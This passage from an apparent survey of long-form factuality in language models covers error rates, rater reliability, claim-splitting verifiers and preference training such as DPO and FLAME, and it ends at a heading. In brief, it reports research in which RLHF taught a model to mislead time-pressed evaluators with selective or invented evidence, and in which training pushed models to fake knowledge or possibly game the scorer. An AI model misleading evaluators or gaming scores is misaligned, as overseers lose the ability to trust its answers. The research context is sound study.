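Min and colleagues suggested two reasons why claims late in an answer were less accurate. Models tend to start with well-known facts such as nationality, and an early error can lead to later ones. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it for about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words on the same 183 people and 140 other topics, such as the Hendra virus, changing only the requested length. An automated checker compared each claim with a Wikipedia page and ran a Google search if the page didn't support it. The checker agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89% of 786 claims.

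As the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words, precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% on biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% on the other topics. Longer answers also contain more claims, so the number of errors grows much faster than the small drop in precision suggests. If a 500-word biography contains five times as many claims as a 100-word one, it contains nearly nine times as many unsupported claims.

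Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes, all on biographies:

- **Early errors cause later ones.** They changed facts in the first sentence, which cut its precision from 97.1% to 83.0%, and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the biography barely moved, from 90.8% to 91.2%. An unsupported claim made another one slightly more likely immediately afterwards, but the effect then disappeared.
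- **The model copes badly with a long preceding text.** They asked for a 200-word section on the person's career after a section on early life. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words changed the precision of the career section only from 92.5% to 92.3%.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words divided between two topics. Covering two topics raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

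The results favour the third explanation. On this account, the model that wrote about Solvander began with the facts it was most likely to get right and added the prize and Toronto when it had few of those left. The evidence is indirect, though, and comes from one model. The checker may also explain part of the drop. Longer answers probably contain more obscure details, which are less likely to appear in Wikipedia or a search result even when they are true, so the checker would wrongly reject more claims.

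### Do ordinary raters notice factual errors?

Preference data usually come from people who compare answers quickly, and these people miss many errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) hired crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, to mark errors in summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five models. The researchers instructed them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, then carefully checked 300 of the examples themselves. They also varied the tone of the answers with a hidden instruction to the model.

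| Tone requested from the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the persuasive answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The researchers acknowledge that their labels cover fewer answers and aren't neutral, but that is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because in a companion experiment crowdworkers gave lower ratings to answers that belonged to a different prompt more than 97% of the time. Lack of time is more plausible. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

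Even the errors that crowdworkers noticed had little effect on preferences. Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group to rate the same answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusing to answer lowered ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less. More assertive answers also tended to get higher ratings (correlation 0.68).

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. Crowdworkers for *Real-World Summarization* (2025) cost almost £800, and only 24% of them passed an attention check designed to be easy. The paper concluded that crowdworkers are unsuited to judging long texts.

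Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, directly measured how this difficulty affects preference labels. They generated 100 pairs of similar factual answers, each roughly five or eight sentences long, and planted one to three errors, such as a wrong date or name, in one answer of each pair. Three non-expert annotators called 18% of the pairs ties on average. In the remaining pairs, they picked the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time. If those choices were used as training data, almost a quarter of them would reward the less accurate answer.

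Training on human approval can also make errors harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human judgements. Paid evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. They accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained this way and 65.1% afterwards, although its accuracy had barely improved. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The evaluators were judging arguments about a text they had little time to read, so the size of the effect may not carry over to biographies.

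### Why an overall grade doesn't solve the problem

A developer could ask another model which of two answers is better overall, without checking individual claims. Findeis and colleagues tried this on their 100 pairs. When simply asked to choose the better text, GPT-4o picked the answer without planted errors 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A longer prompt, which had it write its own answer first, raised this to 78%. When the system checked each claim by web search before deciding, it was right 80% to 81% of the time.

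An overall judgement can therefore be informative, and with a good prompt it nearly matched the search-based method. But the questions included subjects like the Leaning Tower of Pisa, which is probably well covered in a large model's training data. A grader that can't recall when Solvander took her doctorate can't detect that 1938 is wrong. If the grader was trained on web pages similar to the writer's, it may make the same mistake.

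Reading the whole text should at least help graders spot true claims arranged in a misleading order. In Zheng and colleagues' test, it helped only a little. The best overall grader, GPT-4o mini, ranked 64.2% of the pairs correctly, and models with fewer than four billion parameters scored close to 50%.

Graders can also respond to style. In another test by Findeis and colleagues, models had to choose between correct programs and faulty ones written by GPT-4. They chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, and the researchers suspect that the models favoured text resembling their own.

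A grader of Solvander's biography would still have to interpret "the national hydrological office", decide how to treat claims without evidence, and judge whether omitting the dismissal mattered. From a single score, a developer couldn't tell which of those decisions the grader had got wrong.

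## How do automated verifiers split an answer into claims and check them?

Most automated verifiers check an answer claim by claim instead of grading it as a whole. A language model extracts the claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. A search system then looks for evidence, a model judges each claim against that evidence, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. Any of these steps can fail, and later steps rarely correct earlier errors.

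### One biography, five possible errors

A perfect verifier would find ten claims in Henrike Solvander's biography, accept seven of them and report a factual precision of 0.70. Suppose instead that one step goes wrong while the others work.

The extractor usually reads one sentence at a time. From "Henrike Solvander was a Swedish hydrologist" it might produce three claims: she was Swedish, she was a hydrologist, and she was a Swedish hydrologist. The reference work supports all three, so the verifier counts nine supported claims out of twelve and precision rises to 0.75, although the biography hasn't changed. Missing a claim can also raise the score. If the extractor misses the claim about Toronto, precision becomes 7/9, or 0.78, and no later step will look for it.

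Rewriting can fail in a different way, by adding a wrong detail to a claim. To complete the claim about the national hydrological office, the model has to find the word "Swedish" three sentences back. If it writes "Norwegian" instead, the search finds no evidence that Solvander ran such an office. The judge then correctly rejects a claim that the biography never made, and precision falls to 0.60.

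Many verifiers use only the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. Suppose the best extract for "Henrike Solvander died in 1987" ends after her year of birth. The judge then has no date of death to compare with the claim and marks it unsupported, which again gives 0.60.

The judge can also accept a claim that the evidence doesn't support. If a page about the 1961 Nordic Geophysics Prize lists Solvander as a member of the jury, the judge might accept the claim that she won the prize because the name, prize and year all match. This error would raise precision to 0.80.

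When the verifier adds up the verdicts, errors can cancel. If the search fails to find her date of death and the judge wrongly accepts the claim about the prize, the verifier still reports the correct score of seven supported claims out of ten. These errors may not matter to someone who only wants to compare two models. But a developer who used the verdicts to edit the biography into a training example would delete the correct date of death and keep the false claim about the prize.

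### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

In 2023, Min and colleagues built an automatic version of FActScore, their human study of biographies, and later verifiers followed its approach. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google, 2024) adapted that approach to other topics with the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE. In the same year, Song and colleagues designed VeriScore, partly to fix faults they saw in SAFE.

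| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a claim | Any short statement with one piece of information | The same | One event or state, with the details needed to identify it |
| Rewriting | None | A separate model call for each claim | Part of extraction |
| Evidence | Five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page | Five Google queries per claim, three results each | One Google query per claim, up to ten results |
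| Irrelevant claims | Checks them like the rest | Removes them with another model call | Has no filter |
| Opinions and advice | Checks them like the rest | Checks them unless the relevance filter removes them | Skips them |

FActScore can leave a pronoun such as "she" in a claim because it only searches the subject's own page. It prompts a language model with passages from that page, the claim and the question "True or False?" Min and colleagues also tried adding a second test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and uses Wikipedia text to estimate how likely the missing word is. The combined version accepts a claim only if it passes both tests. The table compares the resulting estimates of factual precision with those from human evaluation.

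| Evaluator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT without evidence | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Small LLaMA model with passages and word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

Without evidence, ChatGPT accepted nine in ten of the claims in biographies it had written itself. With evidence, estimates of the share of correct claims came much closer to the true figure. Min and colleagues report an error below 2 points, but only if one chooses the right evaluator for each system. The LLaMA-based evaluator's estimate was nearly exact for ChatGPT's biographies but almost 10 points too low for PerplexityAI's.

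The evaluator with the most accurate total, LLaMA, was worse than ChatGPT at judging single claims. Min and colleagues gave both evaluators claims that people had already extracted and measured how well they found the unsupported ones. On ChatGPT's biographies, ChatGPT with passages had an F1 score of 80.2%, against 70.5% for the LLaMA version. ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims, while LLaMA's errors largely cancelled out in the total. A developer might therefore prefer LLaMA for ranking models, but should prefer ChatGPT for labelling claims for training.

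Min and colleagues examined 30 of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts. In 21 of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim, often because a checker would have to read the whole page to notice that something was missing. In five, the right passage had been retrieved, but other passages led the model to the wrong verdict.

#### SAFE against human raters

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels with those that Min and colleagues' annotators had given to about 16,000 claims. The labels agreed 72% of the time. Wei and colleagues then re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. They concluded that language models can outperform crowdsourced annotators at less than a twentieth of the cost.

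There are several reasons to doubt that conclusion. The annotators had to judge claims by English Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. If Solvander's post in Toronto were real but missing from Wikipedia, an annotator who followed the instructions would have been judged wrong for marking it unsupported. The 72% agreement is also not especially high, because a program that marked every claim "supported" would have matched about 59% of the labels, going by the claim counts and label shares in Min and colleagues' data. Finally, the annotators had less than half a minute per claim, so beating them doesn't show that SAFE would beat a careful fact-checker.

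Song and colleagues add that SAFE was applied to 38 topics but tested against people only on biographies. When they ran its extraction steps on five other texts, the relevance filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 57 claims SAFE produced from a 19-sentence answer about types of knowledge and judged 39 of them faulty. Most of the 39 were vague or repetitive, such as "The implications are significant."

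The choice of search engine seems to matter less for supported claims than for unsupported ones. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia in a copy of SAFE. The copy's counts of supported claims correlated with the original's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82.

#### What VeriScore changed

VeriScore extracts and rewrites claims in a single step. Along with each sentence, it gives the model up to three sentences before it and one after. For the sentence about Solvander's appointment in 1952, that context extends just far enough to include the word "Swedish". The context for the final sentence doesn't include her name, but VeriScore also gives the model the user's question, which contains it.

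A claim passes only if the search results support every part of it and contradict none. If the results show that Solvander taught in Toronto but not for how long, the whole claim "taught for ten years in Toronto" fails. Song and colleagues count both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported.

Three hired annotators compared claim lists from VeriScore and SAFE, and chose VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The comparison favoured VeriScore somewhat, because the annotators had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is built to produce. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money.

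The verdicts are fairly reliable. Three annotators checked the same 50 claims against the same search results and all agreed on 41, so people can do this task consistently. To save money, Song and colleagues trained a small Llama model as the judge, and it reached an F1 score of 0.84 against human labels. Running VeriScore on larger commercial models had cost $1,038 for 400 answers, or about $2.60 each, not far below the $4 per answer that Min and colleagues paid people in 2023.

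### How finely should a verifier split?

Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which can be split into a claim about each state and eventually the claim that California exists. The paper therefore ignores claim size and tests three other properties. The answer must imply each claim. Together, the claims must capture the answer's checkable details and leave out the rest. Each claim must also include enough context that adding more wouldn't change the verdict or the evidence behind it.

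The context test involves writing a second version of each claim with every available detail added, then searching for evidence for both versions. Suppose an answer says that John Smith supported government regulation during a podcast about electric vehicles, and the extractor keeps only "John Smith supports government regulations". A verifier could find evidence that he opposes healthcare regulation and reject the claim, even though the original sentence was true.

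The paper that introduced Claimify compared it with three other claim extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o as the underlying model for each. One of the three was DnD, a 2024 method that splits text into claims and rewrites them in a single prompt.

| Extractor | Claims tested | Implied by the answer | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out | Enough context |
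|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

VeriScore extracts very few opinions but misses 44% of the checkable details, and a falsehood that the extractor misses doesn't lower the model's score. SAFE captures far more of these details but also extracts most of the uncheckable material. About 3,000 of DnD's claims don't follow from the answers. Roughly one in five claims from each extractor fails on context.

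Claimify did best overall, largely because it first removes uncheckable material from each sentence. It also skips a sentence if readers would probably disagree about its meaning, which happened with 3.2% of sentences. Claimify's designers, Metropolitansky and Larson, ran these tests themselves and used GPT-4o for most of the grading as well as the extraction. When they reviewed 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's decisions about which details the claims covered. The tests measure the quality of claims, not how much better claims improve the final verdicts.

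#### Fitting claims to the verifier

In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) examined the verifiers' verdicts and measured a claim's size by its atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of separate facts in it. A claim with one fact, such as "Solvander died in 1987", has an atomicity of 0, and a claim with four facts has an atomicity of 2. They found that hand-written splitting instructions often produce claims whose size doesn't suit the verifier.

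Lu and colleagues propose dynamic decomposition, which uses reinforcement learning to train a program that decides whether to split each claim in two. They reward the program when a split makes the verifier more confident, because confident verdicts were much more often correct. The new pieces join a queue, and the program decides whether to split each of them again. On average, this raised accuracy by 0.12 and confidence by 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1.

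Dynamic decomposition did less well on other data in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026), where it produced an average of only 1.7 claims per input. On long Copilot answers, it recognised 94% of those that people had labelled supported but only 8% of the unsupported ones. A faulty answer usually contains many true statements, and a search for a large piece of it is less likely to find the page that contradicts one detail. Part of the difference may come from the set-up, since Magomere and colleagues gave dynamic decomposition whole answers and the other splitters single sentences.

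Magomere and colleagues trained the splitter itself, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It first imitated splits written by a Llama model 50 times larger. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct formatting, for claims that met a quality checklist, and for helping the verifier reach the right verdict. The last of these rewards is

1 − (p − ℓ)²

where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives to the claims from one sentence, and ℓ is 1 if the whole sentence is supported and 0 if it isn't.

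For the last sentence of Solvander's biography, ℓ is 0. If the splitter leaves the sentence whole and the verifier gives it a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.64. If the splitter instead separates the claims about the prize, Toronto and her death, and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.26 and the reward rises to 0.93. Adding three trivial claims such as "1961 was a year", each with a probability of 0.99, would lower the reward to 0.74. The formula therefore gives a lower reward when a false sentence is split too little or too much. Trivial claims can only raise the reward for a true sentence, which is one reason to have the checklist.

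The table gives averages over six test settings. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported items.

| Splitter | Claims per input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| New prompt, 8B model without training | 7.8 | 69.2% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| New prompt, 405B model without training | 8.7 | 71.1% |
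| New prompt, 8B model with training | 8.1 | 71.8% |

The trained model did slightly better than a model 50 times its size, so training can replace a good deal of computing power. But the gain over VeriScore's prompt is only 2 points, and more than half of it comes from one of the six settings, the long Copilot answers, where macro-F1 rose from 52.0% to 59.2%. The average gain was 1.3 points in the four settings that used biographies, the kind of text used in the reinforcement learning. No splitter reached 60% balanced accuracy on the two collections of complete answers, which include the Copilot ones; guessing would give 50%. One verdict on a whole answer is a crude target, but these results suggest that better splitting won't make a verifier accurate when the evidence is poor or the answer is long.

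Fitting the splitter too closely to one verifier can also lower its score on some kinds of answers. When Magomere and colleagues dropped the imitation stage and the checklist, the splitter produced fewer, larger claims. Its F1 score rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on biographies but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on a set of general-knowledge answers.

Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, applied reinforcement learning at a later step, where a model has one claim and a document to check it against. Their model writes questions about the claim, answers them from the document and then gives a verdict. For the prize, it might ask who won in 1961 and whether Solvander ever received it. One of the seven rewards measures whether each question was needed, by having another model reach a verdict with and without the answer to it:

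- 1 point if the verdict is right only when the answer is included
- 0.5 if the verdict is right either way
- 0 if it is wrong either way
- −1 if the verdict is right only when the answer is left out

The worst question determines the reward for the whole set, so several good questions can't make up for one misleading one. Roy Dipta and colleagues first had a model score each question's relevance, but it gave almost every question about 0.9, including those that led to a wrong verdict.

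A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 5,000 claims reached 86.3% balanced accuracy on the kinds of data it had trained on and 69.8% on others. It matched models more than four times its size. The 16.5-point drop suggests that one small model may not be reliable enough to check long answers on every subject.

### Can verification keep up with training?

VeriScore's running time grows with the number of sentences and claims in an answer. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, found that an average answer had 14 sentences and 23 claims, so VeriScore made 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the judge. These 60 calls took about 100 seconds. That is tolerable for testing a finished model on a few hundred prompts, but a single reinforcement learning step might need scores for 256 answers, which would take about seven hours to score one after another.

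#### One pass instead of 60 calls

VeriFastScore, a faster version of VeriScore by Rajendhran and colleagues, searches with the answer's sentences instead of its claims, so it can collect all the evidence before extracting any claims. It then puts the answer and about 4,000 tokens of search results into one prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on VeriScore's output, lists the claims and labels them in a single pass. GPT-4o did this poorly when prompted with a few examples, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore's.

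VeriFastScore cut the average time per answer from 104 seconds to 23, more than half of which is spent searching. Rajendhran and colleagues describe this as a 6.6-fold speed-up, though the average times give a ratio of about 4.5. At 23 seconds each, the 256 answers would still take over an hour and a half. Rajendhran and colleagues consider VeriFastScore less suited to giving feedback during training.

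The shortcut, VeriFastScore, gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label, gave 18% a different one and missed 15%. Its scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for single answers and 0.94 for averages over whole models, so it is better at ranking models than at grading one answer. VeriScore also makes mistakes, and a model trained on its labels can learn them.

One of the researchers also checked 401 of VeriFastScore's claims by hand and found 8.5% of the verdicts wrong. In three-quarters of these errors, VeriFastScore accepted an unsupported claim, often because the evidence mentioned similar people or events, as with Solvander and the prize jury. It also missed claims in 29% of the answers, and in half of those it extracted claims only from the last few sentences. In Solvander's biography, this could leave the wrong date for her doctorate unchecked.

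Rajendhran and colleagues went further and tried to train a model to output only the score, without listing any claims. The model reached 75% accuracy on its training data but only 45% on test data, and they gave up on it.

#### Skipping the easy claims

To save calls, FaStfact extracts claims from a block of many sentences at once and uses the same model call to judge each claim from memory. If the model gives a definite verdict with high enough probability, FaStfact accepts that verdict and skips the search. For the remaining claims, it downloads whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words, compared with about 24 for a search extract.

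Wan and colleagues compared it with older verifiers on 400 answers that people had annotated, running every verifier on the same underlying model. The human labels gave an average score of 0.792 on a version of F1 at K that also penalises extracting too many claims.

| Verifier | Tokens per answer | Score | Average error in number of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | 5,615 | 0.780 | 3.4 |
| VeriScore | 22,848 | 0.899 | 7.3 |
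| SAFE | 49,622 | 0.960 | 14.3 |

On these figures, FaStfact is cheaper and more accurate. Larger blocks didn't harm extraction, since the number of claims came closest to the human count when the extractor processed at least 28 sentences at a time.

The gap of 0.012 from the human score understates FaStfact's error, though, because errors cancelled out across the five sources of prompts. FaStfact scored biographies far too high, at 0.677 instead of 0.522, and the other four kinds of answer too low. Measured source by source, the gap averages about 0.07. The annotators also appear to have started from FaStfact's own claim lists and corrected them, which would bring the human count of claims closer to FaStfact's than to its rivals'.

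FaStfact sorted 93% of all claims into the same broad category as the annotators, but only 87.5% of claims in biographies. This is a concern for anyone who wants to supervise a model's recall. When the subject is obscure, judging a claim from memory has the same weakness as giving the whole answer one grade.

Reading full pages may also help less than their greater length over search extracts suggests. Song and colleagues read the full pages for 15 claims that VeriScore's search extracts had left undecided, and could confirm only one. Two were too vague to check, and a further search on the other 12 found weak evidence against one.

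#### Running the calls in parallel

The simplest way to save time is to run calls in parallel. The 14 extraction calls don't depend on one another, and neither do the 23 searches or the 23 verdicts, so a system with enough capacity can run each group all at once. Chen and colleagues, at Meta, built a parallel version of VeriScore that cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. At that speed, even checking 256 answers one after another would take about 21 minutes.

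Changing the order of the calls doesn't change their content, so this speed-up need not reduce accuracy. It doesn't fix VeriScore's own errors or reduce computation, since an average answer still needs some 60 calls. At the price Rajendhran and colleagues give, 23 searches per answer cost about 1.7 cents. Over 1,000 training steps of 256 answers each, the searches alone would cost about $4,400.

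## Can machine-made preference pairs replace human labels?

A verifier that takes minutes per answer is too slow to score answers during training, but a developer can run it beforehand and store the results. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used stored scores to train models on biographies and medical answers without any human labels. Their recipe has four steps:

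1. Sample several answers to each prompt from a language model.
2. Split each answer into claims, score the claims automatically and take the average.
3. Pair every answer with every other answer to the same prompt and mark the higher-scoring one as better, dropping ties.
4. Train the model on the pairs with DPO.

Tian and colleagues sampled ten biographies for each of 296 well-known people. Ten answers to a prompt give 45 pairs, so the 2,960 biographies gave up to 13,320 pairs. The medical set covered 150 conditions, with six questions about each condition and six answers to each question.

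### The DPO loss

A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. For one pair, the DPO loss is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where x is the prompt, y_w the better answer and y_l the worse one. π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In words, the loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one, with both measured from where they started.

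Before training, both ratios are 1, so the difference between their logs is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the better answer's ratio then rises to four times the worse one's, the logs differ by 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. A larger β makes the loss level off after a smaller change, which keeps the model closer to its starting point.

The formula uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair scoring 0.90 and 0.89 counts as much as one scoring 0.90 and 0.30. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so it would be the same 0.63 if the better answer became half as likely and the worse one an eighth as likely. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making both answers less likely.

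### Scoring with Wikipedia or with the model itself

Tian and colleagues compared two scorers. The first was FActScore, with GPT-3.5 extracting the claims and a small Llama model checking them against Wikipedia.

The second scorer needs no outside reference. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "When did Henrike Solvander take her doctorate?", and Llama 1 7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group, so if 11 of the 20 give 1941 and the rest are scattered, the score is 0.55. The questions need careful wording because a model asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might divide its answers between the cello and basketball, even if it would consistently answer "the cello" when asked which instrument he plays.

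This score measures how consistently the model answers a question, not whether the claim matches its usual answer. If the biography gives 1938 but 18 of the 20 answers give 1941, the false claim scores 0.9. A model that is consistently wrong also gets a high score.

The table shows FActScore's counts of supported and unsupported claims per answer, with precision in brackets. The "imitation only" models were trained on sampled answers but not on preference pairs. Llama 2 Chat is Meta's chatbot version of Llama 2, trained on human preferences.

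| Model and training | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, imitation only | 13.8 / 12.2 (56.8%) | 10.8 / 6.3 (63.0%) |
| Llama 1 7B, Wikipedia scorer | 14.8 / 3.8 (81.2%) | 10.9 / 4.5 (70.7%) |
| Llama 1 7B, consistency scorer | 10.6 / 2.9 (78.3%) | 12.3 / 6.9 (64.2%) |
| Llama 2 7B, imitation only | 12.2 / 5.2 (70.1%) | 11.8 / 6.8 (63.5%) |
| Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia scorer | 17.1 / 2.0 (89.5%) | 12.5 / 3.5 (78.3%) |
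| Llama 2 7B, consistency scorer | 11.3 / 2.1 (84.6%) | 11.4 / 4.8 (70.4%) |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 19.0 / 6.4 (74.8%) | 9.6 / 5.5 (63.6%) |

The Wikipedia scorer cut unsupported claims in all four comparisons without reducing the number of supported ones. The consistency scorer did almost as well on precision in biographies, but it also reduced the number of supported claims. On medical questions it barely helped Llama 1, which made slightly more unsupported claims than before.

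Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to label the Wikipedia pairs and to grade the results, so the models might have learned to score well on it without becoming more accurate. To test this, they paid people to check answers from Llama 1. The checkers found that precision rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions. The improvement was therefore real, although the checkers measured a medical gain of 18 points and FActScore measured 27.

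Training also changed the writing. GPT-4 judged the trained Llama 1 less conversational on 31 of 40 questions, and some biographies no longer told the person's life in order.

### Why the model should write both answers

A pair includes the Toronto claim only if some sampled answer makes it. When the samples come from the model in training, the pairs reflect that model's knowledge and typical mistakes. A developer who switches to a new base model can rerun the same programs, which takes computing time but no work from annotators.

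*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested preference pairs in which the better answers come from a source with more knowledge. Llama 2 7B wrote biographies of the 183 people from Min and colleagues' study, with 39.1% precision from memory and 55.4% when it could read retrieved passages while writing. Lin and colleagues trained the model on pairs for 500 other people, preferring biographies written with passages over those written from memory. After training, the model's precision from memory fell to 23.5%, and its unsupported claims per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9.

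The preferred biographies contained facts that the model couldn't recall, so DPO rewarded it for writing as if it had looked them up. Training on pairs of answers that the model wrote from memory, with the higher-FActScore answer in each pair marked as preferred, raised precision to 41.6%.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. Before preference training, the model scored 49.2% on their test. Training on pairs of its own answers raised the score to 77.5%, while training on pairs from InternLM2 7B raised it only to 59.4%. When Llama wrote the preferred answers with a reference document in its prompt and the rejected ones without it, training lowered the score to 39.4%.

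Tian and colleagues' Llama 2 results don't quite fit this rule, because Llama 1 generated the training answers for both models. The pairs still worked very well, perhaps because the two models are closely related.

Lin and colleagues' gain from self-made pairs was also far smaller than Tian and colleagues' gain on the same base model. The choice of people probably explains much of the difference. Tian and colleagues tested on biographies of 59 well-known people, whereas Min and colleagues' list includes many obscure ones. If a model recalls almost nothing about someone, none of its sampled biographies will be good, and training it to prefer the least bad one can't supply the missing facts.

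### Facts and helpfulness in one model

A chatbot also gets requests for which factual accuracy hardly matters. Lin and colleagues contrast a request for a brief history of coffee with one for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Their full method, FLAME, first has the model sort prompts by whether they need factual answers, and then changes both stages of training.

In the imitation stage, they started from 3,200 prompts with human-written answers. For each fact-seeking prompt, they showed the pretrained model, Llama 2 70B, five human-written answers to similar prompts, then replaced the human answer with ten that the model wrote. This way, the model could copy the form of a good answer without having to imitate facts it didn't know. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later evidence for the same concern from a study that traced hallucinations to individual unfamiliar claims in instruction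 data.

In the preference stage, the model rated its own answers for helpfulness, which gave one set of pairs. For fact-seeking prompts, a verifier with retrieved evidence also picked the most and least accurate of four answers, which gave a second set. Lin and colleagues discarded a factual pair if its helpfulness ratings differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale, so that the two sets would not conflict.

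The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons, on 805 general prompts, in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the one from the model with standard training.

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Supported / unsupported claims per biography | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard imitation | 21.1 / 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Standard imitation and helpfulness pairs | 24.6 / 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
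| Standard imitation and factual pairs | 19.8 / 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 25.9 / 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Training on helpfulness pairs made the model score much higher with the judge, but added eight unsupported claims per biography. Training on factual pairs alone had a smaller effect on helpfulness. FLAME matched the helpfulness of standard training with about a fifth fewer unsupported claims, though more than half of its claims were still unsupported.

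Sorting the prompts mainly protected helpfulness. Lin and colleagues also tried making factual pairs for every prompt, on top of standard imitation. Precision on biographies was then 46.8%, compared with 45.0% with sorting, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. They also tried sorting sentences, so that the verifier would ignore phrases such as "Of course." This lowered precision to 42.9%, probably because the sorter made too many mistakes.

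### Labels for single sentences

If the preferred Solvander biography still wrongly dates her doctorate to 1938, DPO raises the probability of that date along with the rest of the text. It also lowers the probability of her textbook's title if the rejected biography names it correctly. Two later methods use the verifier's more detailed verdicts to avoid both problems.

#### FactAlign

Sentences in two biographies of Solvander rarely match one to one, so they are hard to pair. *FactAlign* avoids this problem by using Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a training method that needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each item. *FactAlign* treats each sentence as a continuation of the prompt and the sentences before it, and labels it good only if the verifier supports every claim in it. It also labels the whole answer, which counts as good if its F1 at 100 is above 0.75.

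The sentence labels helped. After one round of training, Gemma 2B, a small Google model, reached an F1 at 100 of 77.1% with them and 73.1% without them. Precision was 78.4% with the labels and 73.3% without them.

Three rounds raised F1 from 61.7% to 86.5%, but mostly because the model wrote more. Claims per answer doubled from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Those averages imply that unsupported claims rose from about 15 to about 28 per answer. Llama 3 8B already wrote long answers, and its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29 per answer.

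The whole-answer label encourages this growth. Even with perfect precision, an answer needs more than 60 supported claims to pass the threshold of 0.75, so no accurate one-paragraph biography could count as good. The researchers could move the model towards accuracy or towards detail by changing the mix of labels based on precision and labels based on recall.

The method also depended on preference data about general helpfulness. Without these data, the model often repeated itself, and its F1 after one round was no better than before training.

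#### Mask-DPO

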